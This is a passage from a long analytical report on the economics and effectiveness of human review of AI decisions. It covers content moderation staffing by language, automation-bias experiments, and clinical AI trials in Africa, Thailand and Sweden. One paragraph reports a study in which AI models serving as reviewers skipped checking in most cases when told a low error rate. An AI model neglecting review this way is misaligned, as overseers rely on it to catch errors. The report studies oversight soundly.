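X's moderators are spread across languages much less evenly than Facebook's. X's *DSA Transparency Report* for one April-to-September period lists 1,275 moderators, of whom 1,117 have English as their primary working language and 69 have German. Italian and Bulgarian have one each. Seventeen official EU languages have no primary moderator, although a few people work in some of them as a second language. X says it hired for the languages most common in the reports its moderators review. If the seven languages with a primary moderator are also the seven with accuracy figures, the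 other 17 lack both, as the claim about cost predicts.

Shortages on X also affect languages that AI developers know well. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, as reported by The Media Leader, compared the number of moderators with the volume of posts. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian for 78 times as many posts. Spanish had 7 per cent as many moderators per post as English. YouTube, by contrast, gave most of the languages it covered more moderators relative to volume than it gave English.

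*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated that the moderators X, formerly Twitter, reported for August to October 2023 could have reviewed about 25 per cent of hateful tweets in German but only about 1 per cent in Spanish. Spanish has far more AI training data and tests than most languages, so poor evaluation coverage is unlikely to explain its shortage of moderators.

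Legal pressure might better explain where companies put reviewers. The hate-speech study treats German and English as the two regulated languages, and a company that shifts costs would put its reviewers where regulators can punish it. Facebook's figures fit this explanation less well. Lithuanian authorities sent it 457 orders to act against illegal content in half a year, about nine times as many per user as German authorities did, but Lithuanian has only 11 reviewers, or five per million users. Orders are a crude measure of legal risk, though, because a platform can comply with one cheaply.

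The DSA's language figures don't cover the languages for which AI has the least training data. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua through interviews and a survey of 562 social media users. It chose these languages because too little data exists to build accurate models for them. A platform can meet the EU's reporting rules without publishing figures for any of the four.

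### Which work the people keep

Facebook's use of human reviewers varies widely by type of violation, which suggests that it doesn't simply remove people wherever it can. Software made 99 per cent of the removals for spam, 94 per cent for nudity and sexual activity, 49 per cent for hateful conduct, 15 per cent for bullying and harassment, and 11 per cent for violence and incitement. Software is most likely to need human help with the last three types, since whether a remark is bullying, for example, depends on who says it to whom.

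An informed deployer would do roughly this, so Meta may be informed about kinds of content. It may be much less informed about languages, because a small language produces far fewer removals than a category such as bullying, which produces over a million in half a year.

Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would soon rely less on outside moderators. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta plans for them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

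Social Media Today reports that Meta and TikTok have fewer EU moderators than before. Meta had about 7,700 in its March 2026 figures and about 5,900 in August, a cut of 23 per cent. TikTok had 6,354 in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a drop of 41 per cent, although it had added 64 since the previous half-year. TikTok's software made 94.1 per cent of some 104 million removals without human review.

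A fall in the total number of reviewers doesn't show whether poorly tested languages lost the most. If Meta had cut every language by the same proportion from its 2025 level, German would still have about 490 reviewers and Estonian about two. If it had kept the Estonian team and cut the German one, that would count against the claim. The language tables from before and after the cut could show which languages lost the most, but not how much of the loss was due to cost, because Meta was introducing new software at the same time.

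### Delegation by country

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use the chatbot Claude, separates conversations in which a user hands over a whole task from those in which the user works through it with Claude. In the September 2025 edition, people in countries with low use per head were more likely to hand over whole tasks, even after Anthropic adjusted for the kinds of task. The share of conversations in which users gave an instruction and left Claude to complete the task rose from 27 to 39 per cent in about eight months.

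Countries with low use per head are often poorer, and many of their languages have poor evaluation coverage, so the finding supports the claim, but only weakly. A user in Dhaka who asks for a complete letter may read every line before sending it, and the index would still count the task as delegated. Early users in countries with low use may also be unusual, for example because more of them are programmers. These users also choose how they use the tool, whereas an applicant for benefits has no say in whether an official reads the file.

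### Why these figures can't identify cost as the cause

All of the language comparisons are cross-sections, meaning that they compare many groups at a single time. They can show whether thin review and poor testing occur together, as they may on X and do not for Spanish, but not what would have happened to the Estonian team with a larger budget. A small language needs nearly as many people as a large one to keep someone on duty at all hours, so each review costs more. This gives a company a reason to do without a reviewer even if it has no shortage of money and hasn't cut its budget.

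There is also no count of how often people review automated decisions in each language. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that the DSA does not require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate. Without that information, outsiders cannot work out what share of Estonian removals a person saw first.

Welfare agencies, hospitals and aid organisations don't routinely publish even the figures that Facebook does. To test the claim on benefit decisions, a researcher would need to know how many refusals a person read before they took effect, how many of those the reviewer changed, and how many test cases came from each group of claimants. For hospitals, the researcher would need the share of AI results that a clinician checked, broken down by the patient's language, and the number of local patients in the validation study. Aid agencies would have to give the same figures for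 each camp or district. Surveys of aid workers can show how staff use AI, but they can't replace a record of decisions.

All three would also need to publish these figures for several years, along with their budgets and any software changes, so that people could compare the figures before and after a cut.

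## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Losing human review does harm only if the reviewers were catching errors. In the review-cost formula, *d* is the share of errors they correct, and the benefits-office examples assumed it was one half. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in an AI's output and counting how many of them reviewers notice.

Automation bias lowers *d* in two ways. A recommendation gives the reviewer an answer before she has worked out her own, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Accepting the recommendation also takes less effort than checking it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

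### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors would notice bad advice from ChatGPT. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

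In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for doctors given flawed advice in some cases. The second group received good advice in three cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right about 62 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong.

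Even 62 per cent probably overstates how often the doctors caught errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some who avoided an error had never seen it.

The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem but cannot show whether training reduced it. It also had no group without AI. In a separate trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan, reported by the Lahore university LUMS, those with GPT-4o scored 71 per cent and those without it scored 43 per cent, so trusting a usually reliable AI can still leave doctors better off.

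### Easy errors and hard ones

People catch far fewer errors when they need specialist knowledge to recognise them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82 per cent of garbled numbers and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand the accounting rules to see. One correct figure looked wrong to people who didn't know the rules, and only 21 per cent of the workers accepted it.

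The difference matters for people the tests left out. A benefits reviewer could notice two swapped digits in a farm worker's income, but she would need to know the rules on seasonal earnings to see that the software had averaged the income over the wrong months. Reviewers may therefore catch the smallest share of errors in the cases where the software makes the most.

Reviewers also vary in how many errors they catch. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), most of the experts who labelled medical text accepted between 10 and 20 per cent of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8 per cent and another 58 per cent. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers.

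### Caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance

Reviewers can cancel out much of the benefit of review by rejecting correct AI answers. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. A control group answered without help and got 49 per cent right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 per cent.

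A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on questions that the control group found easy. If 90 of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly on their own, only about 30 would after seeing a wrong suggestion.

The caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. With chatbots that were 96 to 100 per cent accurate, they got 76 per cent of questions right, about 20 percentage points less than they would have by copying every suggestion. On hard questions, they got only 65 per cent right with a chatbot that made no mistakes, though the control group got only 22 per cent. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers began to score lower than the chatbot once it was about 80 per cent accurate.

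The test was harder than ordinary casework because the questions came from areas where trained officials often make errors, and the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. Reviewers who can consult a policy manual and make phone calls should do better.

### Officials who edit AI drafts

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested officials on tasks close to their normal work. When someone in Colorado claims unemployment insurance after quitting a job, an adjudicator may need to send the worker or the employer further questions. Eight adjudicators wrote 788 drafts of such questions for past claims, with a language model's help in some weeks and without it in others. Six members of the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

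All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it did not measurably improve quality, and it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. They sent 22 per cent of the model's drafts unedited and discarded about 1 per cent. The quality reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the model's drafts, so human review improved the output in this trial.

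The trial can't be used to estimate *d*, because the researchers planted no errors and the adjudicators were drafting questions, not deciding who was eligible. An adjudicator who left a draft unedited may have read it carefully and found nothing to change.

The adjudicators also had no backlog. When compared with the questions that the agency had originally sent, the drafts they wrote without AI won 56 per cent of the time and lost 26 per cent. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the adjudicators may have been unusually good, had more time, or taken more care because they were in a trial. If time explains the difference, a staff cut could make review worse even if someone still reads every case.

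The same trial gives some support to the opposing view. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited draft to the questions originally sent in 54 per cent of 90 comparisons, and preferred the original in 31 per cent. Chance could explain the gap with so few comparisons, but an overloaded office might do no worse by sending the model's questions unread.

### The power to override

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what professionals do when they are free to reject a discriminatory recommendation. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In 2023, each participant chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, and could earn more by choosing applicants who performed well.

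About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants more likely to reject the recommendations. In both AI groups, they chose the applicant the AI rated higher only about 55 per cent of the time, even when the two ratings were far apart. This was still enough to change the outcome, as participants favoured women without AI but discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

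Participants overrode the AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred, and most would have earned more by following it. They rejected almost half of its recommendations, which a deployer could mistake for careful review, but the rejections did not remove the discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

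Every participant had the power to override, so the experiment could not measure its effect and does not show that it is useless. A person who cannot change a result has a *d* of zero, even if she notices many errors.

### Effort, time and pay

Accepting too much AI advice can be rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a reviewer who wants to maximise her own reward accepts the AI's answer when

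*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

*P*(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, and *P*(H) is the chance that the reviewer would be right if she worked out the answer herself. She earns *γ* for a right answer and loses *β* for a wrong one, and *λ* is the value she puts on the effort of working it out. Suppose she is right 80 per cent of the time, earns 5 cents for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and values her effort at 1 cent. She will then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 60 per cent of the time. A heavier caseload raises *λ*, because working on one case leaves her less time for the others.

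Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they worked it out themselves. A third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 6 pence bonus for independent answers, but only where the AI's confidence was low.

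On pictures where people tend to outperform the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent, while the flat bonus slightly lowered it. Many people offered the flat bonus chose to solve a picture themselves and then submitted the AI's answer, and some admitted doing so for the money.

People with the targeted bonus took more care and so completed fewer pictures, an average of 23.6 in five minutes compared with 25.4 in the group without a bonus. Their overall accuracy was only one percentage point higher, so they gave fewer correct answers, roughly 15.4 compared with 16.3. In an office with a fixed number of staff hours, more careful review would likewise mean a longer queue.

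Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their workers, but it made no difference. When workers who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, they rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. They also made fewer false corrections, so overall accuracy did not suffer. Many case-handling systems also make it more work to reject a result than to accept it, since an official can approve a result with one click but has to justify changing it. Darapaneni and colleagues list a simple remedy, which is to require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

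The way software presents information can also improve review. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to identify which law a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with software that helped them weigh the possible answers than with software that recommended one and explained it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that cites the relevant passages in court files. The tool improved reviewers' accuracy by 6.0 per cent and cut their time by over 25 per cent. A similar time saving would cut the benefits office's $6 review to about $4.50.

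Such gains depend on reviewers knowing how much to trust the system. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used AI models as reviewers. When the models were told that 3 per cent of drafts contained errors, although the true figure was 30 per cent, they did no checking in 29 of 40 reviews. When they knew the true figure, they did at least some checking in every review. People may react differently, but a benefits office that quotes a benchmark's error rate to its staff could mislead them in the same way about farm workers' cases.

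### Whether reviewing wears down a reviewer's skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers catch a smaller share of AI errors over time because extended use of AI wears down the skills they need for oversight. They start from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Operators get less practice as a machine does more of the work, so they are least prepared when it fails.

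A caseworker who only approves benefit calculations may gradually forget how to do them. Odd results are also harder for her to recognise because she hasn't followed the steps that led to them. As approval requests pile up, she stops reading them closely. If developers use her approvals to train the system, the training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which she will check even less closely.

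The paper reviews existing research and contains no new measurements. Some of its evidence concerns skills related to oversight. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Other research found that experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Programmers have also reported that supervising agents is dull and that they struggle to stay engaged.

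This evidence makes the argument plausible, but it does not show how much a reviewer's catch rate falls after a year. Brain connectivity during essay writing is a distant proxy for the ability to catch a wrongful denial, and programmers may take shortcuts without having lost any skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility rather than an observed effect. Critics may reply that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer with the reasonable but unmeasured claim that following an agent through many steps is harder than judging a search result.

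If they are right, an office might save money by having its staff review AI decisions full time instead of handling some cases themselves, but their catch rate would later decline. A manager could then cite the decline as a reason to stop paying for review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Planted errors would also provide the missing data on how catch rates change.

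### What short experiments leave out

Errors are far more common in most of these experiments than in the work they are meant to represent. The Pakistani researchers put errors into half of the cases, and Beck and colleagues scored their workers on seven figures, four of which were wrong. In the benefits office, only 2 per cent of ordinary decisions are wrong. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which suggests that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors in real work. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones.

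The choice of participants may have the opposite effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no such evidence used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The Pakistani trial shows that experts can have automation bias too, but its patients were fictitious, so the doctors' mistakes harmed nobody.

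A short task also leaves out much of the context of a real decision. An official can phone a claimant or ask a colleague, but she may also have a manager who tracks how many cases she closes. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that customer-service staff who worked with AI agents became faster, but service got worse in the chats the AI was allowed to handle. In the other chats, both speed and quality improved.

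### When weak review is still worth paying for

The measured catch rates can replace the assumed value of *d* in the benefits office, where a wrong decision does $2,000 of damage, of which the office bears 10 per cent. The software is wrong in 2 per cent of ordinary cases and 10 per cent of farm workers' cases.

| Catch rate | Ordinary case: worth to society | Ordinary case: worth to the office | Farm worker's case: worth to society | Farm worker's case: worth to the office |
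|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (misapplied rules) | $12.40 | $1.24 | $62 | $6.20 |
| 62% (estimate for doctors) | $24.80 | $2.48 | $124 | $12.40 |
| 82% (garbled numbers) | $32.80 | $3.28 | $164 | $16.40 |

A $6 review is worth at least that much to society in every row of the table, even when the reviewer misses more than two-thirds of the errors. Society breaks even at a catch rate of 15 per cent for ordinary cases and 3 per cent for farm workers' cases. The office would drop review of ordinary cases even if reviewers caught every error, because each review would still be worth only $4 to the office. Poor catch rates are therefore a weak reason to end review where errors are common and costly.

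These figures assume that reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one. If each such mistake also causes $2,000 of damage, a reviewer who catches 31 per cent of errors does net harm in ordinary cases when she spoils more than about one in 300 right decisions. In farm workers' cases, the limit is about one in 32. Review is thus more likely to do more harm than good where the AI is already accurate, which is a good reason to concentrate it on poorly tested cases.

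Even with nearly perfect advice, the caseworkers in Los Angeles got more than a fifth of their answers wrong, far above either limit. An office could reduce this risk cheaply by having a second person check only the decisions the first reviewer wants to change. If those make up 5 per cent of cases, a second $6 check adds an average of 30 cents per case.

Wrongful denials save the office money, so it has more reason to worry about reviewers who wrongly grant benefits than about reviewers who miss wrongful denials.

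## Trials and field studies in clinics with few doctors

A rule that a doctor must review every AI output does not help patients whose clinic has no doctor. If the rule keeps AI out of the clinic, they get the same care as before. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

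The case for using AI without expert review is strongest where no doctor is available. Suppose a health worker alone chooses the right treatment for 60 of 100 patients, an AI system alone would choose it for 70, and a doctor who checked the AI's choices would raise that to 85. If a city hospital removed the doctor's check, 15 fewer patients would get the right treatment, but 10 more would get it if a village that has never had a doctor started using the AI.

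In low- and middle-income countries, the alternative to AI is more often poor care than no care. *AI for social good*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, estimates that over 8 million people a year die in these countries from treatable conditions, and attributes 60 per cent of the deaths to poor-quality care. An AI system there has to do better than a nurse or health worker.

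To test the argument directly, researchers would have to treat some patients on AI advice alone and compare them with patients given usual care. Most trials have instead tested whether AI helps a clinician who stays in charge.

### AI that advises a clinician

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma rather than a doctor. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious concern. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they make every decision themselves.

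*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool over 39,849 visits. Doctors who rated the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But when the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County.

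Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and analysed about 9,300 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group and 9 per cent of the control group.

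The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting one would take about 139,000 patients, because treatment failure is so rare in primary care. A panel of Kenyan family doctors did judge that the tool improved the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. The tool cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

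In both studies, a clinical officer examined the patient and could reject the AI's advice, so neither tested AI on its own. Michigan Public describes a case that needed both the officer and the tool. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, and the tool prompted her to check his heart. With a stethoscope she heard a sign of a congenital heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The software could not have heard that sign, but Njeri says she would have sent the child home without the prompt.

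The officers did not always use their override well. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. At least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice the panel had rated safe, so the usual mistake was probably to ignore good advice or follow only part of it.

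Officers also accepted harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Officers therefore kept out at most 42 per cent of the harmful advice, within the range of catch rates in the experiments on planted errors. In another 118 visits, the tool helped to remove a risk that was in the officer's first notes.

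Penda's own staff had audited 100 random cases from the earlier version and found no unsafe output. If 7.8 per cent of visits produced harmful advice, as the later review found, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards or saw a different mix of cases. An organisation that does its own local validation can therefore get a reassuring result because of who reviews the cases.

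Doctors who only read the notes may also see improvements that doctors who have met the patient do not. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated each patient. For 491 patients, the doctor was also to rate the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

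The health workers said the advice had helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of visits, and they changed prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. But the doctors found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans and 63 per cent of the revised ones. There were fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

Academic doctors who only read the notes were much more positive. For 59 patients whose plans had serious or changing problems, they found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, while the doctors who had met those patients saw no clear improvement. The academics had more training and may have given more weight to the long-term risks of high blood pressure. The clinic doctors may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up treatment. Either way, the better notes in Nairobi are weaker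 evidence of better care than they first appear.

The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the doctor's (37 per cent) than those that would have moved it further away (34 per cent), although their training had warned them that the AI could be wrong. They reported an AI error in only 0.5 per cent of visits, perhaps because reporting one meant extra paperwork.

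No patient in Kano received treatment based on the AI's advice, so the study doesn't measure the effect of using it without a doctor. But the advice added little when only a health worker reviewed it before it could affect the plan, which is close to the situation in a village clinic.

A smaller study in Lagos produced better ratings. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) had 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers answer 15 questions from women, once with ChatGPT-3.5 and once without. Clinicians preferred the answers written with ChatGPT, mainly because they were more complete and empathetic, but safety ratings hardly changed. The study did not test ChatGPT alone, since a health worker was involved in every answer. Community health workers were less likely than doctors and nurses to disagree with ChatGPT, so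 human review may be weakest in clinics staffed only by community health workers.

Newer models would probably give fewer bad recommendations, but they alone would not make health workers better at recognising those that remain.

### AI answers with no clinician in between

In written tests, AI alone can do better than local clinicians. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Experts scored the answers that general practitioners, nurses and five language models gave to 506 of them. In English, all five models scored higher than the clinicians. The best, Gemini-2, beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. In Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, one model produced unusable answers. The other four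 scored about 0.15 points lower than in English but still higher than the clinicians.

A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43 and a nurse's cost $3.80, though Rutunda and colleagues consider these figures too high because they paid consultancy rates. An AI answer cost $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda.

At these prices, human review costs far more than the AI's answers. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, the answers would cost roughly $63,000 a year. Having experts assess every answer would cost over $13 million, even at a tenth of the rate the researchers paid. Rutunda and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is unsustainable on this scale and recommend developing automated checks.

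Reviewing an answer can be worthwhile even when the review costs more than the answer. At a tenth of the study's rate, a review would cost 92 cents. If 1 per cent of answers contained a dangerous mistake and reviewers caught half of these mistakes, reviewing would pay for itself when the average mistake did more than $183 of harm. Reviewing a sample of one answer in 100 would cost about $130,000 a year.

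The Rwandan test evaluated AI without human review, but it did not include patients, so it can't show whether health workers would have understood and followed the advice. Before the test, nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions submitted, partly because some lacked the information a clinician would need, and linguists corrected the transcripts. Some of the AI's lead came from its longer answers, since clinicians lost many of their points for leaving things out.

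Incomplete questions were a serious problem in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in Britain. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave each participant a fictional medical scenario and asked what the cause might be and what to do. Some participants used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

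When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the control group. Participants using the models chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home, in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, which was no better than the control group.

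In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their answer. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

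No clinician could correct the models in this study, so it is direct evidence about AI without expert review. But the participants weren't ill, the models are now old, and the control group could search the internet in their own language. A person with no internet or clinic might gain more from a chatbot than the participants did. However, standard medical exams and simulated patients did not predict the participants' difficulties, so a newer model's high score on such tests would not show that people can use it well.

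Bad advice can also be worse than none. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's consumer health tool underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies in written cases. If half of people with such emergencies would go to hospital without advice, having everyone follow the tool's advice would lower that share to 48 per cent. A partial replication with five consumer models from three companies did not find a consistently high rate of such errors, so the 52 per cent figure may not apply to chatbots in general.

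Chatbots can also pass urgent cases to people. J-PAL describes a randomised evaluation of PROMPTS, a text-message service in Kenya that uses AI to help answer pregnant women's questions and connects the most urgent cases to health professionals. Women with access reported modest improvements in knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care. As in any system where people review only flagged cases, human review here depends on the software recognising which messages are urgent.

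### Eye photographs and chest X-rays

Medical image software has been replacing expert readers for longer, and some of its early failures had little to do with diagnosis. Google's software detected diabetic eye disease in photographs with over 90 per cent accuracy in the laboratory. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 on its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs and had previously waited weeks for a specialist to read them.

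The software rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also caused delays. The laboratory tests had measured how well the software graded good photographs, but not how often a busy clinic could take photographs of that quality.

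Later results from Thailand were much better. In a 2022 study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the software detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, while specialists reading the same images detected 85 per cent. Those specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure, but the researchers scored the software's readings separately, so the study gives good evidence of its accuracy without human correction.

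A chest X-ray can show who needs a sputum test for tuberculosis (TB), but many places with a lot of TB have few people trained to read one. In its 2021 TB screening recommendations, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. WHO's 2025 guideline on TB and comorbidities keeps this wording.

WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes three evaluations that compared software with humans at reading X-rays for TB. The software scores each X-ray, and anyone whose score is above a chosen threshold goes on for further tests. The evaluators compared how many people without TB each product correctly cleared at a set threshold with how many the human readers did. The populations and settings differed too much to combine the results into a single estimate, so WHO reported ranges. It made its recommendation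 conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

This is evidence for use without a human reader, but a positive score still leads to a sputum test, which can correct a false alarm before treatment starts. A person with TB who scores below the threshold, however, may go home without anyone noticing the mistake.

The right threshold depends on the setting. In the invented example below, a low threshold detects 95 per cent of TB cases and correctly clears 60 per cent of healthy people, while a high threshold detects 80 per cent of cases and clears 90 per cent of healthy people.

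| | Community screening: 10,000 people, 100 with TB | Clinic: 1,000 people with symptoms, 200 with TB |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 4,055 sputum tests, 95 cases sent for testing | 510 sputum tests, 190 cases sent for testing |
| High threshold | 1,070 sputum tests, 80 cases sent for testing | 240 sputum tests, 160 cases sent for testing |
| Extra tests for each extra case at the low threshold | 199 | 9 |

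The low threshold makes sense in the clinic, where it finds one more patient with TB for every nine extra tests. A community programme with 1,500 sputum tests could not use it. Cost pressure can therefore cause harm even where there is no human reader to remove, because a programme that loses funding for tests can raise its threshold, and more people with TB will then go home undiagnosed.

Real populations also differ in ways the table leaves out. Lungs scarred by old TB can look diseased, so the same threshold may cause more false alarms in a district with many former patients. A 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection thresholds*, recommends that programmes set the threshold for their own population and purpose. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes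 a practical way to do this, developed during a screening project in Manila. To learn how many cases it misses, a programme also has to test some people with low scores, which uses up tests on people who will mostly test negative.

The evidence has gaps for some of the uses the recommendation allows. Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital X-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, note that the right threshold remains unclear for community screening, where fewer people have TB. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) also reports that the 2021 advice rested on three products, which their makers have since updated, and that many others have entered the market. WHO responded by assessing products individually and approving six.

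### Fewer readers in Swedish breast screening

Swedish researchers reduced human review much more cautiously. In Sweden's standard breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned over 105,000 women to either standard screening or screening in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score. In the software group, one radiologist read most mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

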